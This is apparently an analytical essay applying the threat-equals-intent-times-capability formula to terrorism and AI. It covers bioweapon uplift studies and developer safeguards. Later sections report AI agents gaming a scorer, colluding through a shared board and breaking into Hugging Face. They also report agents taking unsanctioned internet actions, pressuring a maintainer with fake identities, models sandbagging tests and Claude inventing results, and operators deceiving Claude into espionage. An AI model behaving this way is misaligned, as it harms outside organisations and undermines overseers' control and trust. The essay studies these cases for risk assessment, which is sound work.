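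Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because an attacker can also do research. In another of their examples, an attacker can strike one of two ports. Both sides believe an attack has a 30 per cent chance of success at port A and a 60 per cent chance at port B. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one port, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or split it between the two, cutting deaths to 200,000 at whichever is attacked. A conventional analysis predicts an attack on B and recommends defending only B.

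Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, and if so, he attacks B. Otherwise he attacks A, which the conventional analysis had given no chance of being attacked. Defending B alone would save an expected 540,000 lives, whereas dividing the budget would save 576,000. The defender judged the initial odds correctly but wrongly assumed he could work out the attacker's choice from what he himself knew.

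Records of past attacks can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox give an example with invented records of two types of attack, carried out by elite and ordinary attackers.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

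Type B is about twice as likely to succeed as type A, for elite and ordinary attackers alike. Type B looks weak overall because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. A defender who sees only the top row will therefore protect against type A. If that pushes both groups towards type B, each will succeed about twice as often as before.

Barry Ezell and colleagues, whose defence of the formula had prompted the article, objected that toy examples did not prove the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Their logic is right, but their examples establish only that using the formula can send money to the wrong place, not how often it has done so, and Ezell's doubt about the alternatives remains fair. Cox favours models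 in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses among the defences. These models still require an assumption about what the attacker wants, which in the ports example is only to complete a successful attack.

### The review of the Department of Homeland Security

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was an independent assessment requested by the US Congress. Its expert committee examined six of the department's models and processes. The committee accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sound way to divide up the subject, but concluded that their product was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because the three terms usually depend on one another. It acknowledged that analysts could, in principle, estimate probabilities that captured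 this dependence and still multiply them. But they could not represent feedback so simply, because a choice that affects one term goes on to change the others.

The committee thought much better of the department's work on natural hazards, which it called near the state of the art. Forecasters of floods on the Thames had used a similar formula in the nineteenth century. Engineers can estimate how often a river reaches a given height from decades of records, and a river, unlike an attacker, does not target weak defenses. The formula works best for hazards like these, which involve no intent to harm, although its terms still depend on each other somewhat because better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain.

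For terrorism, the National Research Council found that officials sometimes multiplied the terms and sometimes added them, which gave results nobody could compare. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which awards the department's grants, had set vulnerability to 1.0 for every applicant because it lacked the staff to assess each one. It then gave threat a weight of 20 per cent and consequence 80 per cent. In a simple product such weights do nothing, since they shrink every score by the same proportion. The committee supposed that FEMA was applying them to logarithms, which makes the weights exponents:

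Risk = Threat^0.2 × Consequence^0.8

Doubling the threat would then raise the score by about 15 per cent, and doubling the consequence would raise it by about 74 per cent. Because consequence depended mostly on population, the committee judged that the formula roughly used population as a stand-in for risk.

Other models produced results far more precise than their inputs could support. In one demonstration with made-up data for central Chicago, better security raised an index from 52.48 to 68.78, which the department described as a 31.06 per cent decrease in vulnerability. The committee pointed out that if each figure could be 20 per cent out, the first might be 63 and the second 55, which would reverse their order. It found that none of the department's methods, except those for natural disasters, were yet adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability.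 It recommended writing risk as f(T,V,C), a function of the three terms, so that analysts would have to consider how they interact. It also wanted the department to look for alternatives to fixed probabilities when modelling intelligent adversaries.

### The formula as a checklist

Many practitioners would reply that they never do the multiplication. They use the formula to remember what to ask, such as whether a group has the skill and whether it has the will. The National Research Council endorsed a similar use when it called the framework suitable for "organizing information about risks". Some of the department's analysts already worked this way. In their study of pandemic influenza, they set out the threat, the vulnerability and the consequences separately and left decision makers to weigh them.

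Analysts who use the formula only as a checklist avoid the objections to its arithmetic, because without scores there is no ranking to reverse and no false precision. Dependence between the terms is harder to avoid, because separate headings encourage analysts to estimate each term separately, and they may fill in intent without asking how the defences affect it. A checklist also does not help an agency that has to rank its options. FEMA, for example, awarded more than $7 billion in homeland security grants in 2008 and needed some rule for dividing the money.

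People also apply the rule about zero without using numbers. An official who says "they have no wish to attack us, so they are no threat" is treating intent as zero and concluding that the threat is zero. The reasoning is sound if he has good grounds for thinking that the wish is absent, but often he has only failed to find evidence of it.

### Zero intent and unknown intent

Suppose capability is C, and intent can be anything from 0 to 1. The threat is zero if an analyst has good evidence that intent is zero, but it could be anything from 0 to C if the analyst knows nothing about intent. That range widens with capability, so ignorance of intent matters most for the most capable actors. Evidence about intent can narrow the range. For example, if C is 0.8 and an analyst can show that intent is no higher than 0.1, the top of the range falls from 0.8 to 0.08.

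Reducing the range to one number hides how little is known about intent. Entering 0 treats a lack of evidence as evidence of goodwill. Entering 1 is the worst-case approach, which makes threat equal to capability. Entering 0.5 is as definite a claim as the others and needs as much support, though it may look neutral. The same difficulty arises with a government that has just taken power in a coup, a previously unknown group, or an AI system whose aims nobody can establish.

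Department of Homeland Security staff who protected events such as presidential inaugurations and the Super Bowl ran into this problem in 2010. They often had little or no credible information about a threat to a stadium, but they knew that it was vulnerable and that an attack could be terrible. With the threat at or near zero, the formula gave a risk at or near zero, which they did not believe. They had reason to doubt it, because a threat of one in a thousand, which is easy to round down to zero, means 50 expected deaths when 50,000 lives are at stake.

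FEMA dealt with its uncertainty by giving threat even less weight, cutting it from 20 to 10 per cent in some programmes so that the results depended less on assumptions about terrorists. The National Research Council rejected this approach and said the department should state plainly how little it knew about the threat.

Officials can still make decisions with a range. Brown and Cox recommend listing all the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, which they call an "uncertainty set", and choosing the action whose worst expected result is least bad. In their ports example, the defender may not know whether the attacker can research port B, both ports or neither. On their figures, defending B alone could leave as many as 342,000 expected deaths, if the attacker can research both ports, while dividing the budget never leaves more than 144,000. But if the attacker can research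 neither port, dividing the budget leaves 120,000 expected deaths, compared with 60,000 from defending B alone.

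## Why terrorists and states using AI fit the formula

Unknown intent is less of a problem when an intelligence agency already watches the actor. MI5 has years of evidence about what Islamist terrorists and the Russian government want to do to Britain. If either starts using AI, analysts can keep their estimate of intent and revise only their estimate of capability, as they would for a new rifle or training camp.

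Suppose a group has a 0.5 chance of attempting an attack this year, and an attempt has a 0.2 chance of succeeding. Multiplying the two gives a 0.1 chance of a successful attack. If AI raises the chance of success to 0.6 and intent stays at 0.5, the threat triples to 0.3, although the group is no more hostile.

The increase in capability, 0.4 here, is called uplift, meaning what the group can do with an AI system beyond what it could do without one. Uplift adds no threat when the user has no wish to attack anyone, which is true of nearly everyone who uses a chatbot.

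### Small uplift for many people

A small uplift can still matter if many willing people receive it. An analyst finds the expected number of successful attacks by multiplying each person's intent by their capability and adding up the results. The table shows this calculation for two invented groups, before and after adding 0.001 to everyone's chance of success.

| | Unskilled people | Experts |
|---|---|---|
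| Number of people | 2,000 | 10 |
| Chance that each attempts an attack this year | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Expected attempts | 100 | 0.1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.0002 | 0.3 |
| Expected successes without AI | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Expected successes with AI | 0.12 | 0.0301 |

The uplift is too small to change the assessment of any one person. But the unskilled group makes 100 attempts a year, so its expected successes rise sixfold, from one every fifty years to about one every eight. The experts make so few attempts that the extra help barely changes their expected successes. An agency would be right to worry slightly more about the ten experts if neither group had AI, but with AI the unskilled group is about four times as dangerous.

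The argument depends on how many people are willing to attack and how often an unskilled attempt would succeed, and neither number is well known. When a probability is this close to zero, it is easy to be wrong by a factor of ten, and the group's expected number of successes would then be off by the same factor. The table is also based on the assumption that uplift does not change intent. Some people who want to carry out such an attack presumably never try because they expect to fail, and they may try once a chatbot makes it look feasible. If the number of attempts also doubled, the unskilled group's expected successes would be 0.24 a year instead of 0.12.

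### The MI5 director general's argument

Sir Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, reasoned similarly in his annual speech on 13 October 2026. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he said AI was already "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders and could produce propaganda tailored to the individual. MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. Those attempts are good evidence of what the terrorists wanted from AI, but not of how much capability it gave them.

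McCallum gave the most weight to a misuse that had not happened yet. He said AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons, whether existing or new. In answer to questions, he said that many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons since the 11 September attacks but had not found them easy to get. He worried that relatively unsophisticated people might gain a "capability uplift" if the guardrails on AI systems did not work as intended.

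He was reasoning from long-standing intent to newly available capability. If terrorists have wanted bioweapons for 25 years and still do not have them, lack of capability is a likely explanation, and AI might supply some of what they lack. He did not claim that terrorists had become keener on bioweapons, and his argument does not depend on it. He also paired capability with intent when he spoke of keeping "the capability edge against those who mean the UK harm", as reported in Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026).

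How far AI changes this depends on which capability was missing. Terrorists may have lacked knowledge, which a chatbot can supply, or they may have lacked materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Their intent may also have been weaker than it sounds, since a group that wants a bioweapon may still put its effort into guns and bombs that it knows will work. McCallum's weighting still makes sense, because an engineered epidemic could kill far more people than a stabbing.

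He described a second risk, that AI could generate pathogens nobody has seen before. This would extend what the most capable attackers can do, whereas the first risk is that more people will be able to do what experts already can. Both involve people misusing AI, and he treated the potential risks posed by AI itself separately.

### How researchers measure uplift

To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have AI with similar people who do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison in a working laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that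 block dangerous requests. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and offered 39 four-hour sessions.

Together, the tasks modelled reverse genetics, the building of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had safety training but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main test was whether they could complete a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily account for that difference.

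Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, and those in the AI group who succeeded did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

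For the core sequence alone, the same model gave a central estimate of 1.32. At that ratio, AI would raise capability from 0.066, the share who succeeded without it, to about 0.087. This gain is modest, and the true effect could be a loss.

The trial is better evidence against a very large uplift than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of people to finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few finished that, by their calculation, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. On the other hand, many participants made limited use of the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

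Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also answered. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

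A fourfold gain in answering questions does not mean a fourfold gain in the capability to make a virus. The models could give laboratory participants step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, and the participants still had to do the work by hand. Both studies used models from mid-2025. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the best laboratory figures are for AI systems more than a year older than those available when McCallum spoke.

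Even a precise measure of uplift would not translate directly into risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The likelihood would double if, for example, novices account for a quarter of it now and only their contribution rises fivefold, because 0.75 + (5 × 0.25) = 2. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but any cause of outbreaks that does not depend on novices' laboratory skill would weaken the link between uplift and risk in the same way.

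### Developers' misuse thresholds

AI companies reason similarly when they decide how well to protect a model. They set thresholds, or levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards, and define the misuse thresholds by who could do what with the model's help. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI set the "high" threshold in biology and chemistry at meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, and the "critical" threshold at helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. These two thresholds correspond closely to McCallum's two risks.

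A company can test what a model can do before release, but it cannot know who will use the model or why. It therefore assumes that some users will mean harm and asks how much the model would add to their capability. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift for novices in acquiring bioweapons, which contributed to the company's decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety designation in 2025. The decision did not require evidence that any customer wanted a bioweapon.

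Anthropic has since extended this reasoning to more skilled users. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's 2025 models as well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Safeguards on those models mainly kept novices from recreating known bioweapons. Anthropic could not give the same assurance about the abilities of its newer models, so it restricted a wider range of biological requests on Claude Fable 5. The company acknowledges that testing a model's capability cannot show that anyone would use that capability to make a weapon.

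A company with millions of anonymous users can reasonably assume hostile intent in advance, since some of those users are bound to be hostile. But this makes the capability threshold a poor guide to the size of the threat, because a model can cross it whether ten people or ten thousand want to misuse the model. Safeguards lower the threat by reducing the capability that reaches people who mean harm.

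Once customers are using a model, the company can look for signs of intent. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic scores accounts that it has banned for malicious cyber activity. An account can get up to 35 points for threat, which includes how clear the user's intent is and how skilled the user is. It can also get up to 35 for vulnerability, which here means the model's capacity to enable the harm, and up to 30 for impact. These are the three terms of the wider risk equation, but the maximums add up to 100, which suggests that Anthropic adds the terms instead of multiplying them. If so, an account with no points for threat could still score 65, which may suit investigators who expect users to conceal their aims.

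### GTG-1002

The account with the highest score belonged to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected the group in mid-September 2025. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run publicly available hacking tools. The table shows how the work was divided.

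| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the organisations to attack |
| Breaking in | Scanned systems, found a weakness and wrote code to exploit it (1–4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and keys, and tested where they worked | Authorised access to particularly sensitive systems |
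| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but its analysts attributed the intent to the human operators, whom they identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group. That judgement is sound because the operators chose the victims and decided what to steal. They also lied to Claude, claiming to work for security firms testing clients' defences, and split the attack into tasks that looked routine. A human contractor who believed that story would have helped the spies without intending to spy. Guru and colleagues describe the arrangement as "human intent, AI execution".

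The share of the work that Claude did is a poor measure of the capability it added. Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally made up data, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. It mainly added speed and scale. At its peak, the system carried out several operations a second, faster than any human team could work.

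Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic made the product the attackers used and its report does not set out the evidence for attributing the campaign to China. If the attribution were wrong, whoever directed the campaign would still have had the intent, but intelligence agencies would have raised their capability estimate for the wrong actor.

In a later case, Anthropic linked another group, GTG-20006, to Russian state espionage, partly because one operator spoke Russian and the group mainly targeted Ukrainian officials and companies that supplied military drones. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. The automation made the group faster, but its choice of victims still showed its intent.

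### Where the fit strains

AI can remove some of the steps that used to expose attackers, such as recruiting specialists or asking experts for help. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell had one copy of Claude write code, another do research and a third check the code, so it did not rely on recruited engineers who might have informed on it.

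Suppose an agency detects 80 of every 100 plots during preparation, so 20 reach an attempt. If AI lets more plotters work alone, so the agency detects only 60, 40 reach an attempt. Attempts have doubled, though nobody has become more hostile. If AI also triples the chance that an attempt succeeds, successful attacks rise sixfold, whereas an analyst who revised only the capability estimate would expect them to triple.

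Attackers who use a commercial AI service also leave a new kind of record. Governments and United Nations panels used to piece together weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas Anthropic discovered the Yemeni cell from its use of Claude. But the cell had hidden its purpose by dividing the work among many sessions, and it had already built a simulation toolkit that ran offline, without Claude. The cell also had to test-fire a rocket, which is hard to hide, and the test apparently failed. Software has shortened preparation most for cyberattacks. One suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from first access to bulk theft of a company's data within hours.

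General-purpose tools make it harder to infer intent from capability. Unlike a missile battery, a Claude subscription has thousands of peaceful uses, and GTG-1002 used hacking tools that legitimate security testers use every day. Anthropic finds that sophistication is also no longer a reliable sign of who is behind a cyber operation, because lone criminals can now run campaigns that once needed a skilled team. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts and found only a weak correlation (0.28) between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, though this figure is rough because Claude graded the skill.

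Intent is even harder to judge in biology. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work could have supported a vaccine or a weapon. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military institute, which was partly why Anthropic investigated. The company describes five biological cases and says of the scientists involved, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields like this.

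The scientists may not know the intent either. Anthropic compares this to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. An analyst who read every message they typed would have learned little about the programme's purpose, and people who are openly malicious are usually amateurs.

Readers can easily fill in the missing intent. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that in the same cases scientists had used AI "to develop biological weapons", which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

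Delegation makes the model harder to apply in another way, because an AI can cause harm its operators did not intend. GTG-1002's operators approved the main steps, but Claude chose which internal systems to probe next without waiting for them. An agent in a similar campaign might follow a stolen password into a hospital's network and disable equipment there, although its operators wanted only to copy documents from a defence company. The operators would have intended the campaign but not that harm. States already run this risk with human proxies. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports McCallum's description of Russia paying criminals and exploiting naive volunteers. These proxies may also do more than Russia wanted.

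An analyst can handle this by attributing intent for the campaign to the state and treating the proxy's excesses as a risk the state chose to run. That works while people choose the targets and approve the important steps, but it becomes harder to defend as they hand those decisions to AI too. Anthropic disrupted a small Russian team that was building software for a swarm of attack drones. The team designed the swarm to select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team clearly intended the drones to kill. If a drone killed someone the team would have spared, the team's intent would explain why the drone was there but not why it selected that person.

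## What becomes of the two terms when the AI system is the source

The Russian team wanted its drones to kill people, but an AI system can also do damage that nobody involved wants. An analyst must then decide what to enter for capability and intent, and capability is the easier of the two.

### Capability mostly carries over

A model that can break into a company's network can do so for a criminal or without being asked. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability. A single investigation of the model's capabilities raised concerns about both malicious users and the model acting without authorisation, and OpenAI decided it needed safeguards against both.

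Evaluators can measure a model's capability more directly than intelligence analysts can measure a foreign hacker's. Lin complained that an adversary can hold its exercises out of sight on its own networks, whereas anyone with access to a model can put it through an exercise as often as the budget allows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI for the British government, does this on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, that models try to attack. The table shows results from 2026 on three of these ranges.

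| Range | What it simulates | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A weakly defended company network, in 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system, in 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

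Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the results for the two older ranges, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports those for Zero Energy. In April, AISI had claimed only that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute then spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was solving it in a median of about 15 hours, at a cost of $168.

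A real attacker would face obstacles that the models did not. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and that no security staff were watching for intruders. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

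The results also depend on where the models started. A setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details. An attacker would normally have to gain that access first. AISI plans to test starting points both outside and inside the network.

Armies need access too, but an AI system's operator can grant it by changing a setting, sometimes by accident. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A far more skilful agent could not have done that without permission to change the live system. An analyst therefore needs a list of a system's permissions as well as its test scores, and has to revise the capability estimate whenever the permissions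 change.

Copying an AI system multiplies its capability. A company that can run a model once can run it a thousand times for a thousand times the price, without having to train each copy as an air force must train each pilot. At the median cost of solving Zero Energy, a thousand runs would cost about $168,000. Computing power and money limit the number of copies, and the copies can share what they find.

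Test scores can also be too low. AISI describes its range results as minimum capabilities, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit. A model may also recognise a test and do worse on purpose. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) give the example of a system with very dangerous hacking skills that evaluators wrongly class as a medium risk because it underperformed. Success on a range proves that a model can do the task under those conditions, but a model that fails may still be able to do it. Even the capability estimate may therefore depend on what the system is disposed to do.

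### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the fullest outside account of the agents' motives.

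OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Each had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way, which the test's designers had not planned. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some discovered they could leave messages on a shared internal system. About 1,200 used it as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

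Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it. They had read a paper about the test and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they obtained the flags, so they did not simply submit them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer. Some looked on Hugging Face for records of earlier test runs that might show how the scoring worked. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack.

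The agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist. OpenAI had not set up a scorer to read the agents' records, so they could have passed with the flags they already had.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers. Nothing in this account suggests hostility to Hugging Face, which mattered to the agents only because it might hold something useful. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because it would help the shared research and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. By pooling their work, the group also got further than even a long-running agent of similar ability probably would have alone.

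The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand long transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found its analysis unreliable and worried that it was too charitable. Their conclusion about motive is still fairly well supported, because the agents had spent days discussing the scorer with one another before they attacked. It is less clear how far the agents might have gone. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances, but that question was outside the scope of this inquiry.

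### Did the agents intend the attack?

Whether intent applies to an AI system depends on what the word means. In ordinary speech, and usually in criminal law, intent is a mental state, such as a burglar's conscious decision to take the silver. To apply this meaning to OpenAI's agents, an analyst would have to know whether they had mental states at all. Their written reasoning includes plans, excitement and remarks about ethics, but it doesn't settle the question, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of such things, and the text may not faithfully describe the computation that led to the action. No agreed test exists that would settle it. Under this definition, the agents' intent is therefore unknown rather than zero.

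The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about a system's intent without examining its internal workings. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that people can predict many systems by treating them as rational agents. They work out what the system ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. A chess player does this when she assumes that a computer opponent wants to protect its queen. She doesn't need to know how the program works, and she will usually predict its moves better than someone who tries to trace its code.

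On this approach, the agents' behaviour makes sense if they wanted a passing score and believed that a scorer would check their methods. An observer who assumed this would have expected them to look for information about scoring anywhere they could find it, and would not have expected a ransom demand. But the observer would not have predicted that some agents would give up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others, and would have to add a wish to help to explain it. Motives are easy to add after the event, as Vandepeer complained about explanations of terrorist attacks, so the useful test is whether the same motives predict what the agents do next time.

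Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a more exact test of intent in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). An agent intended an outcome if it would have had reason to act differently had that outcome already been guaranteed. For example, a man carries an umbrella to stay dry. If he were guaranteed to stay dry anyway, he could leave the umbrella at home, so he intended to stay dry. Carrying it also tires his arm, but guaranteeing a tired arm would give him no reason to leave the umbrella behind, so the tired arm is a side effect.

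In simplified form, suppose an agent chose action *a* over action *b* because it expected *a* to serve its goals better. It intended outcome *O* if *b* would have served those goals at least as well once *O* was guaranteed:

Value(*b*, with *O* guaranteed) ≥ Value(*a*)

The table applies the test to the break-in. The answers are inferences from what the agents wrote and did, because nobody has rerun the incident with the outcomes changed.

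| Outcome already secured | Would the agents still have had reason to break in? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to Hugging Face | Yes, since they would still lack information about the scorer | No |
| Knowledge of how the scorer worked | Probably not | Yes, as a means |
| A passing score for every agent | Probably not | Yes, as the goal |

Access to Hugging Face's systems also passes the test, because agents that already had access would not have needed to break in. The agents therefore intended the intrusion but did not intend to hurt the company, even though the intrusion was itself most of the harm.

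An advantage of this test is that researchers can run it. They could tell some agents that they had already passed, or give them a full description of the scorer, and see whether they still attacked. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because they had no access to the research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. They did find that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, as one would expect if the score was the goal.

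All of these readings must account for what the system treats as real. In a separate set of incidents, Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic says the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected by mistake. A model that believed the victims were part of the exercise could have intended to break in without intending to break into a real organisation's systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* is more critical, describing a model that kept pursuing its goal after it had identified a problem in the course of its reasoning.

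### The warning from ape research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at AISI, warned researchers against reading human motives into AI models. They compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water" and "bird" when it saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of its signs copied those its teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in work on scheming: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions and too little theory about what would count as scheming.

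The Hugging Face transcripts contain many passages that readers could easily read too much into. One agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board. Interpreting this as joy, and the attack as a conspiracy, goes well beyond the evidence. The quotations are also a selection, because the investigators had far more text than they could read and used AI agents to find interesting passages.

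A defender of Dennett's approach can reply that prediction needs no claim about minds. "Agents with impossible tasks will look for ways to fool the scorer" is true or false whether or not the agents feel anything. This answers the objection to mental language, but researchers would still need controls to support the prediction. They would have to compare agents that had impossible tasks with similar agents that had solvable ones, and count how many in each group cheated.

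The motive of OpenAI's agents also matters to people defending against these systems. If the agents had been hostile to Hugging Face, the company could have expected them to attack it again. But they were after information about a test, so better relations with Hugging Face would not have prevented the attack, and the next victim could be anyone who has something an agent finds useful.

### Propensity as a substitute

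Propensity is how often an AI system behaves in a given way under stated conditions. Evaluators can measure it by repeating a test hundreds of times, which they could not do with a terrorist, and they need not decide whether the system intended the behaviour. For instance, AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs in AISI's cyber evaluations and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent.

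AISI's own agents caused an incident a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack began. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. He refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

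The overall rate was 8 per cent of runs, but it varied greatly by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are weaker evidence about the model than they would be if the nine runs had been independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one long line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, and one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

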